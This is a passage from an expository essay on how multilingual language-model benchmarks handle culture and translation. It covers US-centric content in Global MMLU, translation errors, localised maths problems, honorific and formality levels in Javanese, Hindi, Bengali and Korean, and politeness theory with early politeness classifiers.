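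The finding that models' scores varied more between languages on the sensitive questions than on the others is more reliable. The standard deviation was 3.9 points against 3.2 in languages with plenty of training text, and 4.6 against 3.4 in those with a moderate amount. The smaller number of sensitive questions explains less here, because every language has the same 792, and an unusually hard selection would lower all the scores together. Something about these questions seems to carry over less well from one language to another, although the translation could be the cause.

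### What a high score on these questions means

The name "culturally sensitive" is misleading because a model mainly needs knowledge of the United States to answer these questions well, not sensitivity to the user's culture. If the percentages above apply to the whole sample, about 355 of its questions have a culture label. Only about four of those labels are for African culture, so a model could get all four questions wrong and still score 99 percent on the 355.

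The Aya Expanse and Command R models, which Cohere designed for use in many languages, tended to rise in the rankings on the sensitive questions in languages such as French, Japanese and Portuguese. The rise shows only that they did relatively better on a set of questions mostly about American and European matters, not that they understand French or Japanese culture.

Similarly, Anthropic's average of 94.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 on *Global MMLU* can't come from the agnostic questions alone. If 28 percent of the test is sensitive, a model with that score must answer at least 78 percent of the sensitive questions correctly. This is good evidence that the model can recall American history and law in many languages, but the score hardly depends on whether it knows Kenyan history and law.

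The main problem with these questions is proportion. A test with hundreds of questions about one country and a handful about a continent measures usefulness to the two populations very unequally. Unlike the invented test with 911, most of these questions don't penalize correct local answers. The date of an American election is the same in Swahili as in English, and somebody in Nairobi may well want to know it. Some questions could penalize a correct local answer, however. The law question about the encyclopedia salesman doesn't mention a country, so a model that applied the law of the user's country could lose the point.

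*Global MMLU* recommends reporting scores on culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions separately, and acknowledges that labelling the cultural questions does not make the test inclusive. The agnostic score is better for comparing languages because it depends less on knowledge of a single country. A low score on the sensitive questions would matter to a student in Manila preparing for an American law school, but not much to most other people there.

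### Cultural content and translation errors

Translation errors unrelated to culture can also lower scores outside English. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) looked for such errors in EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. Three language models marked mistakes in the translated items, and a mistake counted if at least two models agreed on it.

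In MMLU, 15 to 32 percent of items contained a mistranslation or similar inaccuracy, depending on the language, and 82 percent of these errors were serious enough to damage the meaning. Serious translation errors may therefore affect nearly as many machine-translated MMLU questions as local knowledge does. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had such errors in 17 to 35 percent of its items. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, had the highest error rate, at 74 percent of items in Latvian.

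These figures are rough because the judges were language models and people did not check their verdicts on a large scale. The method also can't detect the problem the *Global MMLU* annotators were looking for, since a correct Polish translation of a question about the US Senate would pass.

American content and translation errors affect comparisons between languages differently. Every language version contains the same American questions, so a model that knows little about the United States loses points in all of them. This creates or widens a parity gap only if the model recalls American facts better in one language than in another, which is plausible for languages with little text about the United States. Translation errors can create a gap because they are more common in some languages than in others. Thellmann and colleagues found fewer of them in Germanic and Romance languages than in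 Baltic and Balkan ones.

Correcting the translation doesn't always raise scores. *Global MMLU* compared human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translation in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translation in Yoruba. The paper suggests that these models learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, which made the poorer version more familiar. The paper did not test this, but if the explanation is right, a machine-translated benchmark overstates how well such models handle Yoruba as people write it.

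### Same language, different places

To separate the effect of content from that of language, *Cultivar* keeps the language fixed and changes the place that the text is about. Its developers chose 200 FLORES sentences with at least two names of people, places, organisations or the like, and left out those on medicine and science, where the names are often the same everywhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted new versions for 27 locales. Annotators accepted 70 percent of the drafts unchanged and edited most of the others. The team then had 32 open-weight models translate the original and rewritten sentences into English.

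*Cultivar* scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference, and multiplies it by 100. Suppose the reference is "The mayor of Pune opened the bridge" and a model writes "The mayor of Pune opened a bridge". The output matches 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 3 of 5 triples and 2 of 4 sequences of four. The geometric mean is 0.64, so the sentence scores 64, although only one small word is different. In practice, researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test, and *Cultivar* uses pieces of words instead of whole words. The scores depend heavily on wording, and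 a difference of one or two points is small.

Rewriting the sentences hardly changed the models' ranking. For every locale, the rank correlation between BLEU scores on the original and rewritten sentences was at least 0.93. Anyone who only wants to choose the best translation model could use either version. But high correlations are easier to reach when models differ greatly in ability, and these models ranged from one that could barely translate to one with 122 billion parameters. The ranking could change more among a few strong models with similar scores.

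The average score also changed little, falling by 0.49 points. Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X-PPO-7B account for this drop, losing 8.9 and 9.7 points respectively. No other model lost more than 2.3, and the remaining 30 gained 0.1 on average. *Cultivar* suggests that the two models may have adapted too closely to FLORES during training, although they did not reproduce words from the original sentences unusually often.

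The team rewrote the Chinese sentences for four countries and the Hindi ones for three. The change in average BLEU score from the original sentences differed by country, as the table shows.

| Source language | Content about | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 |
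| Hindi | India | +1.00 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 |

Models translated Chinese sentences about the United States better than those about China or Singapore, although people who write in Chinese presumably write more often about China and Singapore. This advantage did not extend to Western content in general, since Chinese sentences about Britain and Hindi sentences about Germany also lost points. In Hindi, sentences about India scored almost as well as those about the United States on BLEU, but clearly worse on chrF, a similar measure based on sequences of characters. Across languages, there was no general penalty for places outside the West, and the largest gain, 2.53 points, was for Malagasy sentences about Madagascar.

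A Chinese speaker also counted the errors that ten of the models made in the Chinese sentences, and found 277 in total in those about China, 279 in those about Britain and 199 in those about the United States. Converting Chinese names into the Latin alphabet, a difficulty that the other two sets don't have, caused 54 of the 277 errors. The American advantage was largely confined to small models, as the counts for the Qwen3.5 family show.

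| Model size (parameters) | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 60 | 59 | 45 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 36 | 23 |
| 9 billion | 21 | 20 | 13 |
| 27 billion | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 35 billion | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 122 billion | 9 | 7 | 11 |

The differences in the three largest models are too small to mean much. Since one person made these counts, they can't prove that the bias disappears as models get larger, but they give little reason to expect the bias in the strongest current models.

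The sentences themselves also have limits. Only one annotator worked on each locale, and the annotators seem to have had different standards. The Filipino annotator kept 193 of the 200 drafts, while the one who adapted Hindi sentences to Germany kept a single draft. The sentences only had to be plausible, not true. Singapore's low score could therefore reflect unusual names in one set of drafts as much as any general weakness of the models. Because all translation was into English, the results don't show how well models write about Singapore in Chinese.

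### Whether any question is neutral

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) rejects the division into cultural and neutral questions. It cites the 28 percent as evidence that MMLU is not neutral, though people often treat it as such. It argues that every other decision in testing also carries cultural assumptions, including the choice of tasks, what counts as well-structured writing, and the rating scale. In research that it cites, Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high marks, so the same average rating could mean different levels of satisfaction.

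This is a fair criticism of the word "agnostic". The *Global MMLU* annotators judged whether a correct answer required local knowledge, not whether people elsewhere would have chosen to ask the question. Some questions are still more cultural than others. The annotators marked 68 percent of the humanities questions as requiring such knowledge, but 2 percent of those in science, technology and mathematics, so the latter are much safer for comparing languages. Oh and colleagues still consider equal performance across languages an important goal, but they want tests to measure more than that.

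School mathematics word problems are a good test of the objection because their arithmetic doesn't depend on culture but their stories do. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) took 1,198 English problems from GSM8K and replaced American names, foods, currencies and other details with equivalents from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. The numbers and the language stayed the same, so translation errors can't affect the results. Fourteen models tried every problem three times, and a problem was counted as solved only if all three attempts were right.

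Every model did worse on all six versions than on the original. The typical model lost between 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on the country. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 64 percent on the original problems, lost up to 5.9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model, lost between 0.3 and 1.1 points, and most of its differences were not statistically significant.

Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, ran a similar experiment with versions of GSM8K for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa as a whole. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points on the African version, averaged over five wordings of the instructions. Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer model, did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the American one.

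Unfamiliar culture is only one possible reason for the drops. Models have probably seen the original GSM8K problems during training, as Karim and colleagues point out, in which case any rewording could lower their scores. They also cite earlier work in which new names and numbers changed models' scores even though the setting stayed American. To isolate the effect of culture, an experiment would have to compare the foreign versions with a version that replaces the American details with other American details.

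A model's errors after a name change may have little to do with culture, as an example from Tomar and colleagues shows. Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, and the model must calculate his total hours over four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, correctly answered 36. When Jim was renamed Li, Sujin or Ken, it left out the multiplication by three and answered 12. The problem requires no knowledge of China, Korea or Japan.

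Karim and colleagues present Mistral Saba's small loss on the Pakistani problems as a sign that familiarity helps. The model, trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.25 points on them. But it lost only 0.33 points on the Haitian problems, a difference of one answer out of 1,198, and its regional training can't explain that small loss.

Some of the rewritten problems are also strange. In one original, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars door to door. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell sai bhaji, a dish of spinach and lentils, and the question is how many sai bhaji are in a box. A Pakistani pupil might find this version more confusing than the original. A language model chose the replacements in the experiment by Tomar and colleagues, and three computer science students of Indian origin checked them for all five regions.

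Current leading models are much better at mathematics than any model in these two experiments, and have less room to lose points on school problems. More recent evidence suggests that the effect persists in some cases. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) has two versions of each suitable problem in five Arabic dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. One is only translated, and the other also uses local names, places, currencies and ways of writing numbers. Comparing them separates the effect of localisation from that of translation within the same dialect. Across eleven models, localisation generally lowered accuracy. Even when a model's overall score stayed about the same, the set of problems it solved could differ substantially between the two versions.

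Language models now rewrite such problems well enough that developers may leave the work to them, but the results can contain cultural errors. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 60 GSM8K problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them to the relevant country. All three models chose the same replacement for a detail in only 33.5 percent of cases. In every language, each model's versions had less variety in names, foods and other details than the English originals. Some Bengali versions meant for pupils in India used Bangladeshi currency, and others turned an Easter egg hunt into an activity for the Muslim festival of Eid.

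The changes were also often superficial. In one Sicilian version, Sharon became Carmela and her dollars became euros, but the tooth fairy stayed. The main annotator did not know Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so the study is more reliable on what the models changed than on whether the changes were appropriate. Its findings are still a reason for caution about benchmarks that start from a model's drafts, as *Cultivar* does. An annotator who sees one draft at a time can correct the wrong currency, but is less likely to notice that the same few names and foods recur across 200 sentences.

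## Formality: languages that force a choice English does not mark

An English question shows names, foods and currencies, but it usually doesn't show a level of respect, because English grammar seldom requires one. In many other languages, even a simple sentence has to indicate the speaker's relationship to the listener or to the person being discussed. A translator from English therefore has to add information that the original doesn't contain.

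Formality is one dimension of register: how far language suits an official or public occasion rather than a private one. Formal language often, but not always, contains honorifics, which are words or grammatical forms that mark respect for a person. Taguchi and colleagues explain that Japanese has a polite register, which presupposes a listener and is common in conversation and television news, and a neutral register, which is normal in books and newspapers. A Japanese newspaper article is therefore formal without being grammatically polite.

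Honorifics can mark respect for the person addressed or the person spoken about, and the level of respect can differ between them. A pupil telling a friend about the headteacher may use familiar forms towards the friend and respectful ones for the headteacher.

The best-known way to mark respect for the person addressed is the choice between a familiar and a polite word for "you", such as *tu* and *vous* in French or *du* and *Sie* in German. Linguists call the familiar form T and the polite form V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*, and the choice between them the T-V distinction. English once had it too, with "thou" and "you". In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Roger Brown and Albert Gilman explained the choice by power and solidarity. An officer says T to a soldier and receives V because their power is unequal, while solidarity leads friends to exchange T and strangers to exchange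 V. The two can conflict, as when a child addresses a father, whose power calls for V but whose closeness calls for T.

Later researchers objected that the choice also depends on mood and setting, as Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, a study of Hindi and Bengali. When a cricket team loses, for instance, angry fans may drop the honorifics they normally use for the players. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no universal theory of honorifics exists and that researchers must study each language separately. A benchmark designer therefore can't work out the right form for Hindi from the rules for French.

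### One English sentence, several translations

"She is a doctor" can be translated into Hindi as *ve chikitsak hain*, with a respectful pronoun and verb, or as *vaha chikitsak hai*, with plain ones. Nothing in the English sentence favors either, and Hindi has no neutral version. The respect is for the person spoken about, so the choice arises even in an encyclopedia article that addresses nobody in particular.

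Javanese, which more than 98 million people speak, combines both kinds of respect. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, distinguish four levels, from Ngoko, the most informal, through Ngoko Alus and Krama to Krama Alus, the most refined. Their first example is a sentence about a woman called Mbak Srini eating pecel, a vegetable dish. The verb for eating is *mangan*, *dhahar*, *nedha* and *dhahar* at the four levels. They present the levels as a ladder, but the words in this sentence also fit a grid:

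| | Familiar towards the listener | Polite towards the listener |
|---|---|---|
| No special respect for Srini | *mangan* (Ngoko) | *nedha* (Krama) |
| Special respect for Srini | *dhahar* (Ngoko Alus) | *dhahar* (Krama Alus) |

The verb *dhahar* honours Srini, whoever is listening. Politeness towards the listener is marked elsewhere in the sentence, where a word ending in *-e* in the left column ends in *-ipun* in the right one. To translate "Srini is eating" into Javanese, a translator has to know who Srini is and who is listening, which the English sentence doesn't specify.

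Mukherjee and colleagues warn that leaving out an honorific for a respected person can seem disrespectful. But always using the most respectful form can also be a mistake. In Javanese, formal speech can feel awkward in everyday situations, as Aji and Cohn (2025) point out in *LORAXBENCH*, a benchmark for 20 languages of Indonesia.

### How scoring hides the choice or punishes it

The translator of a multiple-choice question chooses its level of formality, and the model only picks an option, so the score doesn't depend on which level the model would have used itself. An assistant that spoke to every Korean customer as if to a small child could get the same score on MMMLU as one that used the appropriate level.

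Translation tests have the opposite problem, because each reference translation is at a single level and a good translation at another level loses points for nearly every word that differs. Farhansyah and colleagues used BLEU, the word-overlap measure described earlier, to compare versions of their Javanese sentences at different levels. Ngoko sentences scored about 10 against their Krama versions and 8 against their Krama Alus versions, while GPT-4o's imperfect translations from Indonesian into Ngoko scored 28. By this measure, a correct Javanese sentence at the wrong level scores much lower than a flawed translation at the right level.

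Aji and Cohn found little overlap between the formal and casual versions of their own texts, with BLEU scores of 8 in Javanese, 13 in Sundanese and 7 in Madurese. In Javanese, even the word for "me" changes, from the casual *aku* to the formal *kula*. A low score on a translation test in one of these languages could therefore mean that a model translates badly, or that it translates well but at a different level of formality from the reference translation.

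### What translators are told

Clear instructions could at least make translators choose a level of formality deliberately, but those for FLORES leave most of the choice open. Reviewers of the original translations could mark "wrong register" as an error. When *No Language Left Behind* extended the benchmark to 204 languages, it added a phase in which translators and reviewers agreed on an approach before starting, and translators received feedback on overall style and register. This allowed each language team to settle on a level of formality, but it didn't ensure that different teams made comparable choices.

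The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) now maintains the collection under the name FLORES+. OLDI's *Translation guidelines* tell translators to keep the tone of the source and to use a formal tone for encyclopedic text, but don't specify an honorific level for any language. For Japanese, "a formal tone" could mean either the polite register or the neutral one.

Taguchi and colleagues found that the Japanese sentences in FLORES+ are polite throughout, although they come from written sources such as Wikinews. The polite register may suit the one-third of the collection taken from children's books, but Japanese newspapers do not use it to report events. Mukherjee and colleagues also found mostly neutral forms in 100 Japanese Wikipedia articles. A system that translates news in the style of a Japanese newspaper therefore loses points on FLORES+ for its verb endings.

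The Japanese checker for Taguchi and colleagues marked no sentence as "wrong register", understandably, since each polite sentence is acceptable by itself. A reader would notice the mismatch only by considering where the text would normally appear, which a sentence-by-sentence review doesn't encourage.

In Javanese, the instruction could mislead translators in a different way. Aji and Cohn note that the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in the casual register. Translators who use a formal level because the text is encyclopedic would be following an English idea of how an encyclopedia should sound.

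Other tests inherit these decisions. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), a multiple-choice reading test in 122 language variants, takes nearly all its passages directly from FLORES. Its translators, who had to write matching questions and answers, received the passages and were told to follow them where a translation could be ambiguous.

Benchmark creators can give translators more precise instructions. Aji and Cohn had professionals translate Indonesian texts into two named registers each of Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. For Javanese, these were Ngoko (casual) and Krama (formal). The instructions explained that the casual register was for talking to friends and the formal one for parents, bosses, teachers or strangers. Anyone who uses the benchmark therefore knows which register they are testing, although the instructions don't tell a translator which register a given English sentence needs.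 OLDI's *Related projects* lists another parallel test with several registers, BOUQuET, as a potential alternative to FLORES.

### Testing whether models recognise and choose the right level

Machine translation researchers have tested formality directly since at least 2022. The CoCoA-MT dataset, released that year, paired English sentences with a formal and an informal translation to check whether a system produced the requested level of formality. More recent tests evaluate general language models and also cover languages with more than two levels.

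Farhansyah and colleagues built one of these, called Unggah-Ungguh after the Javanese term for speech etiquette. It has 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary whose example sentences already had level labels. The first task was to name each sentence's level. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven general models, was right 53.5 percent of the time, while always answering "Ngoko" would have scored 35 percent. A simple program that looked up each word's level in a dictionary reached 88 percent, and a small model trained on part of the data reached 96 percent, so the levels are fairly easy to tell apart for anyone who knows the vocabulary.

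The paper concludes that general models favour Ngoko, probably because most Javanese text online is Ngoko. This is true of some of the smaller models. Sailor2 8B, a model for South-East Asian languages, labelled nearly nine in ten sentences Ngoko, judging by its published error rates. GPT-4o, however, labelled about 1,650 sentences Ngoko and about as many Krama Alus, although only 601 were Krama Alus, and it never chose Ngoko Alus. It most often mistook Ngoko Alus for Krama Alus, which also has respectful words for the person spoken about, so it seems to have recognised respectful words without identifying whom they honoured.

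The last task, which is closer to real use, gave each model 160 scenarios describing a situation and the social positions of two speakers, and asked it to write one line for each speaker. A student talking to a teacher should use Krama Alus, for example, while the teacher may answer in Ngoko, which is the unequal pattern that Brown and Gilman attributed to power. Depending on the model, 41 to 49 percent of the first speaker's lines were at the right level, and 55 to 60 percent of the second speaker's. (The paper's table shows that models did better with the second speaker, although its discussion reports the opposite.) Explaining in the prompt when to use each level did not reliably help.

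These scores are probably a poor measure of the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B produced almost nothing usable when rewriting sentences from one speech level to another, yet it scored within five points of GPT-4o in the conversations. This is probably because the models mostly wrote Ngoko whatever the situation, so their scores largely reflect how many of the scenarios called for it. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

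Aji and Cohn tested whether models understand each register, not whether they choose the right one. They report that all models handled casual Javanese better than formal, and found no consistent pattern in Sundanese or Madurese. Their untested explanation is that formal Javanese is rare in written text, while Sundanese and Madurese speakers use their formal registers more often, including online.

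The detailed results suggest that the Javanese difference shrinks in stronger models. The tables mislabel all three languages as Javanese, but the first pair of columns is probably the Javanese one. If so, Qwen 7B scored more than ten points lower with formal Javanese when deciding whether one statement follows from another. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than two points on any of the six tasks and did slightly better with the formal version on three. But a model that understands formal Javanese may still use it with the wrong people.

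### Respect in Hindi and Bengali

To judge a model's choices, researchers need to know which forms people use. Mukherjee and colleagues collected about 10,000 articles each from the Hindi and Bengali Wikipedias, nearly all of them about people. They used GPT-4o to label whether each article's first paragraph used honorific pronouns or verbs for its subject. On a sample of 100 articles per language, the labels agreed with those of native speakers 93 percent of the time in Hindi and 85 percent in Bengali.

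Honorifics appeared in 77.9 percent of the Hindi articles and 86.6 percent of the Bengali ones. Famous people were more likely to receive them, and infamous people, children and foreigners less likely. In Hindi, about 82 percent of men and 68 percent of women received honorifics. In Bengali, the figures were 88 and 85 percent. Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani education campaigner, receives honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi.

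The Hindi gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, fame and several other characteristics, but they did not control for profession. If the women with articles are more often actors and the men more often politicians, part of the gap could come from attitudes to those professions. Even if that were settled, the figures would only describe how Wikipedia's editors write, and whether a model should copy those editors is a question of values.

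Native speakers also disagree about individual cases. Two speakers of each language said which form they would use in 100 such articles. Their agreement scores were 0.75 in Hindi and 0.60 in Bengali, where 1 is complete agreement. A test that accepts only one form per person would therefore mark some educated native speakers wrong. The right form also depends on the kind of text. In a pilot study, the researchers found that newspapers used honorifics for almost everybody.

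The researchers then had six models write paragraphs about subjects from the same collection. Each model wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, and also wrote in English and then translated its own text into one of those languages. The table shows the percentage of the resulting paragraphs that contained honorifics when the prompt gave the subject's name.

| Model | Hindi, direct | Hindi, via English | Bengali, direct | Bengali, via English |
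|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim 2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

In each language, five of the six models used fewer honorifics when translating from English than when writing directly, often by a wide margin. This is the best evidence here that going through English removes honorifics, because each model translated its own text. The drops are also mostly too large for labelling errors to explain. But the prompt for direct writing listed the subject's age, fame and other characteristics, while the prompt for translation gave only the name and the English paragraph. This missing information may explain some of the loss. When the subjects were invented and had no known name, only four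 of the six models used fewer honorifics after translation.

A model can use too many honorifics. In Bengali, Llama 3.1 8B used them for almost everyone, including people Bengali editors would not use them for. Apart from GPT-4o, these are small models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

### Korean levels on request

The most recent results are for Korean. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), from a project by the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, tested voice assistants for cars. Korean has six traditional speech levels, which speakers mark mainly on the verb at the end of a sentence. *LoCar* uses the three most common today. *Hapsyo* is formal and polite, and suits safety alerts or a first meeting. *Haeyo* is polite but less formal, and is the usual choice for AI assistants. *Hae* is for close friends and family.

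The researchers told eleven models which level of formality to use and counted an answer as correct only if every sentence used it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 81 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 83 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 20 | 72 |
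| HCX-007 | 24 | 22 | 75 |
| Average of all eleven | 66 | 55 | 87 |

Models handled the casual level well but often mixed up the two polite ones. HCX-007 had one of the lowest scores, although it comes from the Korean company Naver. The models nearly always understood what drivers wanted, so a general test of usefulness would have missed most of these failures.

Many of the failures may be mild. An answer that slips from *hapsyo* into *haeyo* is still polite, but one such sentence fails the whole answer, so longer answers are more likely to fail. This strict rule suits a carmaker that wants a consistent voice, but it is a weaker measure of how often a Korean driver would be offended. Outside researchers can't check the examples because the dataset includes BMW's proprietary material and is not public.

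*LoCar* also measures whether a model can follow an instruction about formality more than whether it can choose the right level, because the prompt always specifies the level. In the Javanese conversations, the prompt described both speakers' positions. Ordinary chatbot users who type a question in Korean or Javanese rarely add their age, status and preferred form of address, so the model has to guess from the way they write. None of these tests covers that situation, although it is probably the most common one.

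### Why automatic grading is unreliable here

Grading free answers in many languages by hand is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Jeong and colleagues checked how well this works for honorifics. They had three annotators give each of 251 answers a yes-or-no grade for level, then compared the majority grade with those of eight judge models. The models agreed with people only 69 percent of the time on average, and 56 percent for *hapsyo*.

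For *hapsyo*, people accepted 21 of the 54 answers, or 39 percent. Three of the eight judges agreed with people on exactly 39 percent of the answers, which is what a judge would get by approving everything. These judges may have gone wrong by checking only whether the answer sounded polite.

The researchers then added a rule. A model splits the answer into sentences, and a program checks how each one ends. *Haeyo* sentences typically end in *yo*, for example, and *hapsyo* sentences in *da*, *kka* or *o*. If any sentence has an ending used only at other levels, the answer fails. Otherwise, the judge model decides as before. The judge is still necessary because some endings, such as *da*, occur at more than one level.

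With this rule, average agreement rose from 69 to 94 percent, and agreement on *hapsyo* rose from 56 to 97 percent. GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges the researchers finally chose, went from 48 to 100 percent on *hapsyo*. These numbers may be somewhat too high, because the researchers added the rule after seeing the judges fail during calibration and report no separate test on fresh examples. People also agreed with each other less about *hapsyo* than about the other two levels. Still, the rule is so simple and the improvement so large that most of the improvement should carry over to new Korean answers.

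Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their approach won't carry over directly to other languages. A word list could do a similar job for Javanese, since Farhansyah and colleagues' dictionary program identified the formality level of 88 percent of sentences. Hindi is harder because the respectful pronoun *ve* is also the ordinary word for "they", and the respectful verb has the plural form. A program that only looked for these forms would mistake a sentence about several doctors for a respectful sentence about one.

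## Politeness: when a courteous reply breaks the local rule

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out. An Iranian passenger would insist on paying, because both know the driver made the offer out of courtesy. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to introduce taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which what people say often differs from what they mean.

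Politeness includes conduct, such as what to offer, what to refuse and how long to insist, as well as wording. The visitor could speak formal Persian with every pronoun and verb at the right level of respect, and so pass any test of honorifics, but still make the mistake of accepting the free ride and leaving the driver unpaid.

### Face and the choice of a strategy

Much of the computational work on politeness starts from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which studies Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and proposes a theory for all languages. The theory centers on face, the public self-image that everybody wants to keep. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without impositions from others, and positive face is the wish for approval and appreciation.

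Many ordinary acts intrude on the listener's freedom, as requests do, or deny the listener approval, as criticisms do. The speaker therefore decides how much to soften the act. Someone who needs a car can say "Lend me your car" without softening the request. They can also use positive politeness, which appeals to the relationship ("You're always so generous, could I take your car?"), or negative politeness, which reduces the pressure ("I'm sorry to ask, but would you possibly be able to lend me your car?"). Or they can drop a hint, or not ask at all.

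The choice depends on how heavy the threat is, which the theory expresses as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as ranked in their culture. With invented scores from 1 to 5, asking a close friend for a pen might have a weight of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while asking a new boss for a month off might have a weight of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. The theory predicts that speakers soften heavier acts more.

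R can vary by culture, so the theory can accommodate the taxi example. Accepting the offer costs the driver his fare, and perhaps Iranians consider this a bigger imposition than visitors do. But nobody could derive the Iranian rule from the formula without already knowing how Iranians rank a free ride. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* defends much of the theory but criticises its relative neglect of R.

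### The objection from Japanese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that the theory does not fit Japanese. In one of her examples, a Japanese speaker saying "Today is Saturday" (*kyoo wa doyoobi da*) has to choose between *da*, the politer *desu* and the very polite *degozaimasu*, depending on the relationship with the listener. But telling someone the day of the week doesn't impose on them, so there is no threat to soften. Matsumoto thinks that Japanese speakers are mainly acknowledging their position relative to others, and that the wish to protect one's own territory is alien to their culture.

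Sachiko Ide made a similar objection and proposed two kinds of politeness. Under volition, a speaker picks a strategy, such as a joke or a hedge, to achieve something. Under discernment, *wakimae* in Japanese, a speaker follows what the situation and everyone's rank require. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traces the importance of discernment in Japanese partly to the language's many expressions of attitude towards the context, and partly to a sense of self that separates the in-group from outsiders. According to Pizziconi, Ide and her colleagues considered discernment fundamental to politeness everywhere, but more prominent in Japanese than in American English.

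Some defenders of the theory answer that a superior's power adds weight to everything one says to him, even a statement of what day it is. Haugh (2006), in *Emic Perspectives on the Positive-Negative Politeness Distinction*, finds this incoherent. Telling people that it is Saturday, when they have just asked, threatens neither their freedom nor their wish for approval, yet under the theory's formula it can still count as a threat. Pizziconi also thinks these defenders fail to explain what the honorific would be softening.

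Pizziconi's own defence concerns another of Matsumoto's examples, the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, literally "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto saw it as an imposition that is still polite, which the theory should rule out. Pizziconi points out that *doozo* usually accompanies offers and invitations, and that the humble verb form suits only acts that don't harm the listener. The greeting therefore works more like a compliment, because it treats the listener as somebody with favours to give. This is positive politeness, which the theory covers. Japanese speakers also soften criticism without honorifics, for example by turning "you are overexcited" into a tentative question, which suggests that they do care about other people's territory.

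This explains the greeting convincingly, but not "Today is Saturday". *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited* (Song, 2017) also gives the critics some experimental support. It found that the size of an imposition affected judgements of politeness among people from the United States and Latin America, but had no statistically significant effect among East Asians. That support is limited, because the lack of a significant effect in one group does not prove that the groups differ.

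A full account probably needs both kinds of politeness, and they call for different tests. A tester can learn a good deal by looking for apologies, thanks and hedges if politeness consists of strategies. But if it consists of acting according to one's social position, the same sentence can be right from a friend and wrong from a student, so the test has to specify who is speaking to whom. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a more recent shift towards studying politeness as something people negotiate during an interaction.

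### What English-trained classifiers learn

A politeness classifier is a program that labels text as polite or impolite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) presented an influential early one in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, and created what researchers now call the Stanford politeness corpus. The corpus contains nearly 11,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people living in the United States rated each request on a scale from very impolite to very polite.

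The researchers then turned strategies from Brown and Levinson's theory into features a program could detect. On a scale where the average request scores 0, requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87. Those with "please" in the middle of a sentence, as in "Could you please say more", averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start averaged −0.30, probably because an opening "please" tends to introduce a command. A classifier using these features and individual words separated the politest quarter of the Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter with 83.8 percent accuracy, close to the 86.7 percent people achieved.

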